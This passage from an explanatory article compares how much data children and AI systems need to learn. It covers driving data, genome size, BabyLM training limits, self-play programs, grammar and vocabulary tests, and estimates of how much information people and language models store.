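Patel estimates that the gap is still three to four orders of magnitude when the teenager's 16 years are included. The recorded human driving doesn't fit that estimate, because it is less than one order of magnitude larger than those 16 years. The estimate fits if the count includes simulated miles, or the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its software, according to the LessWrong post. At the same speed, Tesla's miles come to 800 million hours, about 10,000 times the teenager's waking life.

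But a system that could already drive covered most of those road miles. Waymo and Tesla may later train on some of them, but counting them all as training data is like counting the miles a person drives after passing a driving test as practice for it. Baniodeh and colleagues used no autonomous miles.

The 447,000 hours leave out other learning, though. The models in that study receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users from a separate perception system, which presumably has its own training data. Waymo also uses vision-language models to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic. If we count the teenager's childhood, we should also count the images and text used to train those models.

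Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, but he thinks people would still win a fair comparison. He argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive as well as a person in 30 hours. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

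The post's author replies that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, and gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, which is almost 900 times the teenager's practice but less than a quarter of the teenager's waking life.

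A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, which the post describes, shows how much earlier knowledge can contribute. People played a simple platform game in which the researchers had disguised the things players normally recognize, such as ladders and monsters. Masking the main visual cues together raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Similar changes to a smaller game hardly affected a reinforcement learning program, which had no such knowledge. People playing the disguised game still knew how to see and move around, and they expected objects to persist. The experiment can't show how much of this knowledge came from childhood and how much from evolution.

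### How much evolution could have passed on

Some people describe evolution as the human pretraining run. The genome limits how much this run could have passed on. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Patel gives the size as 3 gigabytes, which counts one byte per letter. The correct maximum is a quarter of that, which strengthens his argument that the genome has no room for a trained model's parameters. He estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take 5 terabytes, almost 7,000 times the size of the genome. The strengths of the brain's connections wouldn't fit either. Storing even one bit for each of the 100 trillion synapses he assumes would take 12.5 terabytes.

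Evolution therefore can't have passed down the equivalent of a trained model, with each connection already set. Patel suggests that it found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define the errors that training reduces. In this account, each person does the equivalent of parameter training during their own life.

A small genome can still greatly affect how much data a child needs, because a short rule can strongly affect what a learner gets from its experience. One such rule is to reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. The LessWrong post credits rewards of this kind with helping the program Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari games, including some in which points are so rare that most programs never find them. A commenter on the post cites a study in which researchers built general assumptions about objects,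 physics, agents and goals into a program by hand. The program then learned Atari-style games from nearly as little experience as people need.

The genome's closest counterpart in a machine is therefore the training code and the developers' design choices, which also take up far less space than the finished parameters. The experience that shaped the genome is a separate and enormous quantity, because every ancestor's life tested a version of the genome. Anyone who adds those lives to the human total should also add to the machine total the experiments that led researchers to its design. It is usually simpler to leave both out and say so.

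Evolution also doesn't explain why trained models need so much data for each additional skill. Patel notes that an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors, while developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have. The LessWrong post counters that a leading model can use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once. Both observations can be true, because Patel is counting the data needed to change a model's parameters, while the post's example concerns the information a trained model needs in its context to do a task.

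### Ten readings of the same text

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. A model that trains for ten epochs on a 100-million-word corpus reads a billion words. The BabyLM challenge now limits both corpus size and total words read, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains. The last column shows how long a child in the average Denver home would take to hear as many words as the model may read.

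| Track | Corpus limit | Exposure limit | Time for a child to hear as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10 million words | 100 million words | 21.6 years |
| Larger | 100 million words | 1 billion words | 216 years |

The first BabyLM challenge limited the size of the corpus but not the number of passes over it. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, say that people probably don't go through their input in anything like epochs, but do replay some of it in memory. They add that repeated passes are very useful for training neural networks. The organizers of the second challenge also argued that people can keep learning from their memories of language. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers didn't justify this claim, which assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

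The organizers introduced the exposure limit in *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), after finding that entries using more computing power tended to score higher. Choshen and colleagues, who kept the limit in 2026, accept that memories may help a child learn, but consider hundreds of exposures to every sentence implausible. They also want to reduce the advantage of teams that can afford long training runs. They set the limit in words rather than epochs because teams may define an epoch differently, and any words the model generates during training count toward the limit.

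The rules also let an outside model trained on any amount of data write text for the entry or score its answers, and only the text it writes counts toward the limit. An entry with a small corpus may therefore have had help from a model trained on far more text. But if the entry learns from the outside model's probabilities for each word, every word the outside model was trained on counts too.

According to the LessWrong post, training for up to four passes (epochs) on the same text can reduce a model's errors on unseen text almost as much as training on the same total amount of text without repetition. This doesn't show how much the last six of BabyLM's ten epochs help.

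A model can also get more from a corpus by rewriting it. The post describes a method in which a model learns to turn one document into another on the same subject, then writes new documents to add to the training text. With the same number of training tokens, this worked better than repeating the corpus and gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original text. The added documents increase the word count, but all their information about the world comes from the original corpus or from a separate model that the researchers used to match similar documents.

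Repetition can also occur within a single epoch. Baniodeh and colleagues cut 447,000 hours of driving recordings into 541 million overlapping 16-second examples. The examples total 2.4 million hours, more than five times the length of the recordings.

### A child's repeated routines

A child's running-word total already includes repetition. If a parent reads the same 500-word picture book every night for a year, the child hears 182,500 words from it, about 4 percent of a year's words in the average Denver home. So the matching quantity for a model is the number of words it was trained on, including repeats. Comparing the child's total with the size of the corpus leaves out any repeated passes through the corpus during training.

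It is less clear whether the 365 readings are one experience repeated or 365 different ones. Choshen and colleagues write that children don't experience repeated exposure to their input, which is true if repetition means exact copies. A model receives identical tokens in every epoch, while the parent's voice and the child's questions and vocabulary change from night to night.

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people remember how a word sounded and the contexts in which they heard it. For example, if a word often comes before a consonant, speakers are more likely to drop its final "t" or "d", even when no consonant follows. A child who hears a familiar phrase again can therefore still learn something about how people use it.

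The same question applies to the model's text, because a web corpus contains many stock phrases and copied passages. A count of running words includes every repetition for both the child and the model. A count of distinct material would have to remove duplicates from both by the same rule, which for the child means deciding how different two bedtime readings must be to count separately.

### Practice that a learner generates itself

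Some programs need little outside data because they create most of their own practice. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the program of that name about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. It beat the human score in 15 games, but the results varied widely. In Asterix it scored 61,810 points against the human's 8,503, and in Private Eye it scored 100 against almost 70,000.

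The two hours cover only the time the program spends playing the game. While playing, it also learns to predict what each action will lead to, and uses these predictions to try out moves before making one. It later revisits old situations with its improved predictions. In tests on simulated robots, it considered 32 imagined situations per decision, or 3.2 million for every 100,000 decisions. The two hours also leave out the years of earlier experience of the player whose score it beat.

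AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, trained on 40 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 11,000 years to play as many. Byrnes considers the objection that AlphaZero needed perhaps 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". He replies that the 40 million would still be an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

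These games can be treated as computation on the grounds that they add no facts about the world beyond the rules. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that the range of situations a program encounters in self-play grows directly with computing power, while recordings of human driving are costly to expand. The games can also be treated as data, because the program adjusts its parameters to fit them, just as it would with recorded games.

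The dispute also depends on how much people practice in their heads. Byrnes says that someone who replays a memory or imagines a chess game is mostly ignoring their senses, so the mental practice replaces sensory data instead of adding to it. This applies less to replay during sleep, when there is little sensory input to replace. A commenter suggested that people may unconsciously run simulations far faster than real time. If so, a count of waking hours would miss much of their practice, but Byrnes finds the idea implausible.

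Reporting both totals avoids having to settle this. In the table, the AlphaStar figures are the LessWrong post's estimates for DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The driving figures come from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

| Program | Data from outside | Practice it generated |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules | 40 million games |
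| AlphaStar | 18.5 years of human games | 13,300 years of games |
| Simulated driving | 30 minutes of human driving | 63 years of driving |

In the driving experiment, many copies of one program drove together in a simulator, while a penalty kept their behavior close to that of the human drivers. In tests with recorded traffic, the program caused a collision in about 0.7 percent of trips, compared with 1.6 percent for a model that had learned mainly by imitating 52 days of human driving. The 30-minute figure excludes the real recordings that supplied the simulator's road maps and starting positions.

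The 30-minute figure is more useful to a developer who has to collect recordings, but someone comparing the program's learning with a person's also needs the 63-year figure.

### A checklist for matching the two counts

- Start both counts at the same stage. A count from birth matches one that starts with an untrained model, and a count from the first lesson matches one that starts after general training.
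- Include the data behind every ready-made part of the machine, such as a perception system or a teacher model, if the person's earlier experience counts.
- Leave out evolution, or include the research behind the machine's design as well.
- Leave out anything the learner did after training unless it went on learning from it.
- Count every exposure on both sides, or only distinct material on both sides.
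- Give data from outside and self-generated practice as separate totals.

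## Comparing what was learned with what was received

Two learners can receive the same amount of data and end up with very different skills. An alternative to comparing totals is to choose a skill, set a pass mark on a test of it, and ask how much data each learner needs to pass:

data ratio = data the model needs / data the person needs

A ratio of 10 means that the model needs ten times as much data to reach the same skill.

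### One ratio worked out

English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", where someone other than "you" would laugh. Yang and colleagues cite research in which children, by the age of three years and 11 months, judged such sentences as adults do. The team trained small language models on child-like corpora of several sizes and tested them on 500 pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model passed a pair if it assigned lower perplexity to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50 percent.

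The models scored 75 percent after training on 50 million words and 92 percent after 100 million, so they needed somewhere between those amounts to reach the pass mark of 90 percent. A child in the average Denver home has heard about 18 million words by the age in question, so the models needed between 2.7 and 5.5 times as many words as the child. Frank's lower and upper bounds for the child widen that range to between 1 and 21 times. Even the highest of these ratios is far smaller than the ratio of totals, which is about a million to one for DeepSeek's model and a five-year-old.

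Other constructions give very different results. The last column of the table shows OpenAI's original GPT-2, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 7.5 billion words. The ages come from separate studies of children.

| Sentence to reject | Age when children manage it | Words heard by then | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words | GPT-2, 7.5 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
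| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 3 years 11 months | 18 million | 65% | 92% | 44% |
| "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | from 3 years | 14 million | 68% | 82% | 95% |
| "The boy said the girl likes himself" | about 6 years | 28 million | 53% | 73% | 78% |
| "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 4 years 7 months | 21 million | 55% | 52% | 79% |

On the last construction, the models still scored at chance after 100 million words, and even GPT-2 fell short of 90 percent. The ratio for that skill is therefore above 350. A much newer model, GPT-5.4, passed 90 percent in every category, but nobody can calculate its ratio without knowing the size of its training corpus.

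The "wanna" row shows that the kind of text matters too. GPT-2 had 75 times as much text as the largest child-like corpus and did worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-2 learned mostly from written text, where "wanna" is rare. More text of the same kind may never be enough to teach a construction that hardly ever appears in it.

These ratios are rough. The children in the original studies answered questions or judged sentences, while the models were scored by comparing probabilities, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. The word counts also leave out the models' repeated passes through each corpus.

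### Vocabulary in children and language models

A single pass mark gives one point on each learner's curve. In his August 2026 study of vocabulary, Frank compared the whole curves.

The data on children comes from five collections of parents' vocabulary checklists, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese. Frank included only children whose parents had filled in the list at least three times. He analyzed the words children said rather than those they understood, because parents report speech more reliably.

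In simplified form, his model of how hearings add up to a known word is

log odds of saying a word = child's ability at 18 months + κ × log(age / 18 months) − difficulty of the word

The odds are the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, a hearing counts the same at any age, and if it is higher, later hearings count for more. The values for the five collections were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 11.5, the value for the largest English collection, the odds that a child says a given word triple between 20 and 22 months. At a κ of 1, they would rise by only 10 percent.

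Frank also fitted a version with κ fixed at 1. In that version, the estimated ages at which children learn the checklist words ranged from 5 months to 21 years, although the records cover only children aged 8 to 36 months.

Nobody counted the words these children heard, so Frank converted age into input at a constant 561,000 words a month, based on transcripts from 42 other children. That is over 40 percent more than the Denver average, but a different constant rate would shift the children's curves without changing κ. A rate that rose with age could produce some acceleration, but four sets of recordings showed no significant rise. To explain a κ of 11.5 by input alone, a child would also need to have heard almost 2,900 times as many words by 24 months as by 12.

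Frank trained models with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on transcripts from the CHILDES archive. He measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a word in context, because a language model doesn't start producing words at a particular moment. He tracked surprisal for 609 words from the checklist, each in about 50 passages that the models had not trained on. As training data increases, a word's surprisal falls along an S-shaped curve whose steepness can be expressed in the same units as κ.

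He did this in two ways. In the first, he followed single models through training as they read the same 24 million words up to 20 times. In the second, he trained 180 separate models on samples of half a million to 24 million words, to avoid mixing new data with repetition. The values clustered around 1 in the first series, and the second showed no acceleration either. When Frank applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's records, two of the English collections still had typical values of 8 and 10, so the difference between children and models doesn't come from using two methods.

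Each doubling of the models' training data removed about 20 percent of the error that more data could still remove, whether the corpus was small or large. For children, the equivalent share grew with age.

Frank offers two kinds of explanation. Children's memory and speed of processing improve over these years, so an older child may get more out of each sentence. Children also work out new words using the language they already know. For example, if a cup and an unfamiliar object are on the table, a child who knows "cup" can guess that a new word refers to the other object. He thinks simpler input is an unlikely cause, since parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level and presenting text in order of difficulty hasn't helped language models.

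The main weakness of this comparison is that the two scores measure different things. To get credit for a word, a child has to pronounce it and a parent has to notice, while a model only has to predict it. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from children getting better at speaking. Frank acknowledges this and calls for direct tests of vocabulary.

### Why the ratio depends on age

If children accelerate and models don't, no single data ratio can describe the difference between them. Suppose a child has a 10 percent chance of saying a particular word at 20 months. With a κ of 11.5, the chance reaches 90 percent at about 29 months, after 47 percent more input. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so a learner with a κ of 1 needs 81 times the input it had at 10 percent to make the same progress. The ratio of that learner's input to the child's is therefore 55 times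 larger at the 90 percent mark than at the 10 percent mark.

That example goes beyond the evidence, because Frank's models covered only a 48-fold range of data, and a fall in surprisal isn't the same as a chance of speaking. Still, the comparison clearly depends on the child's age. By Frank's estimate, a one-year-old has heard nearly 7 million words, and most children that age say only a few. Children look like slow learners at age one but far more efficient than the models at age three. Anyone who quotes a ratio should also give the child's age and the pass mark.

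### Grammar scores after 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge fixes the amount of data and compares skill, instead of fixing skill and comparing the amount of data. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". Individual adults choose the correct sentence about 90 percent of the time, and their combined answers are correct 96 percent of the time.

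The first four rows of the table come from Bazin and colleagues, who give two different figures for GPT-BERT at 10 million words. The last row combines scores from two papers. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports the highest score among ten leading entries in September 2026, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026) reports the best English score in the larger track in May 2026.

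| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, BabyLM baseline | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa, trained on Wikipedia | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, first challenge | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, second challenge | 71% or 81% | 86% |
| 2026 leaderboard | 73% | 81% |

The best model trained on 100 million words scores four points below an individual adult and ten below the combined answers. The 2026 scores are lower than GPT-BERT's, but they don't show that the field has gone backward, because GPT-BERT was trained with no limit on repeated passes and the 2026 figures predate the final results.

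The scores also show diminishing returns. MiniBERTa scored 59 percent after a million words. Increasing the data tenfold added 14 points, and a second tenfold increase added 7. Raising the pass mark from 73 to 80 percent therefore means training this model on ten times as much data.

On BLiMP, a model trained on a small corpus can score almost as well as one trained on a huge corpus. Charpentier and colleagues report that some entries in the 2025 challenge scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained its models of that size on trillions of tokens. Judged by BLiMP alone, nearly all of that extra text would seem useless.

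Other tests separate the small models from people much more clearly:

- On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes recognizing paraphrases, every entry in the 2025 challenge fell short of human scores, even after extra training on each task.
- On a test of basic world knowledge, most 2025 entries scored between 48 and 56 percent, where guessing scores 50.
- On a test of keeping track of which objects are in which box, the ten leading entries trained on 10 million words in 2026 scored between 17 and 29 percent. There are five possible answers, so guessing would score 20.
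- On a test of conversational norms, such as giving a relevant answer, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

A model trained on 100 million words, four times as many as a typical five-year-old has heard, comes close to adults at choosing between two versions of a sentence, but still not at using the information in a passage.

### Tests that suit one learner better than the other

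BLiMP includes only sentence pairs on which people largely agreed, which helps people score well. Bazin and colleagues add that each adult judged 335 pairs, while the models judged all 67,000. But people can also tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version beside it, which the test doesn't measure.

The scoring method can also distort a model's result. Wasserman and Beauchemin trained a model on 92 million words of French. It scored 86 percent on sentence pairs written for Quebec French, higher than any English entry in their comparison scored on BLiMP. It scored 76 percent on a French translation of BLiMP, but only 34 percent on a translated supplement to BLiMP, well below chance. They attribute the lowest score partly to how common the words in the translated answers were. In other tests, where a model answers with a single token, they found that the tokenizer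 and the wording of the answers affected scores more than what the model had learned. Someone who calculated a data ratio from the 34 percent would conclude that the model had learned nothing.

Two reasonable measures can respond differently to the same data. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank kept the training text at 100,000 words but drew it from 1 to 18 children's homes. Using all 18 homes improved the prediction of new speech by about 0.36 bits per word, but grammar scores showed no clear trend.

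### How much a person stores

Some researchers estimate how many bits a learner has stored instead of testing a skill. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019), Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi made this estimate for an adult English speaker who knows 40,000 words.

| Kind of knowledge | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
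| Word forms | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Word meanings | 40,000 words × 300 bits | 12,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Syntax | Ruling out wrong ways to group the words in sample sentences | about 700 |
| Total | | about 12.5 million |

The total is 1.56 megabytes, and word meanings account for 96 percent of it. By age 18, a person who has heard speech at the Denver rate has received 83 million words, or about 440 megabytes of text. That person has stored about 1 byte for every 280 received, or roughly 0.15 bits per word heard. The optic nerves deliver 1.56 megabytes in less than a second.

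The figure for meanings is the least certain. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a position in an abstract space and count the bits needed to locate it. That count depends on how many dimensions the space has and how precisely a speaker must place each word. Their estimates for all five kinds of knowledge together range from 0.1 to 5 megabytes. None of these figures includes what a person knows about the world beyond the meanings of words.

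The psychologist Thomas Landauer made a broader estimate in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took a memory test. By comparing their scores with those of people who were guessing, he calculated that they had retained about two bits for each second of study. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this comes to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The optic nerves would deliver about 3,200 terabytes over 70 years of 16-hour days, roughly 26 million times as much.

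Landauer's figure covers what memory tests can detect. Estimates of what the brain could physically hold are far larger. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) repeats a calculation by Zheng and Meister that multiplies 100 trillion synapses by about five bits each to get roughly 50 terabytes (the exact product is 62.5). But someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes.

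The 50-terabyte estimate also assumes that synapses store memories. Cook doubts that they store lasting memories, partly because every two weeks the brain replaces most of the tiny spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. He proposes that the machinery for reading DNA stores memories instead. His proposal is speculative, but it shows how little is settled about where the brain stores them.

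### How much a language model stores

Storage is easier to measure in a machine. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As they added more sequences, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of a model's storage size is not usable memory.

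The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 182 gigabytes. However, the models in the experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the limit may differ at larger sizes.

| Learner | Received | Stored | Received / stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speaker at 18, language only | 440 megabytes of text | 1.56 megabytes | 280 |
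| Person over 70 years | 3,200 terabytes through the eyes | 125 megabytes | 26 million |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 60 terabytes of text | up to 182 gigabytes | at least 330 |
| Frank's vocabulary models | 128 megabytes of text | up to 56 megabytes | at least 2.3 |

The similar ratios in the first and third rows are a coincidence, because the person's figure includes only knowledge of the language, while the model's is an upper limit on everything it could memorize, including facts and whole passages. The fourth row shows that a model's capacity isn't a measure of what it has learned. At one bit per character, the text in Frank's corpus contains only about 16 megabytes of information, so his models had enough capacity to memorize all of it, and they still learned words at a steady rate.

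The number of bits in a piece of knowledge also doesn't predict how much data a learner needs to acquire it. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that knowledge of syntax takes up less than 100 bytes, yet after 100 million words, Yang's models were still guessing which word to move to the front of a question. Only about 0.2 percent of the sentences in their child-like corpus showed directly which rule was right.
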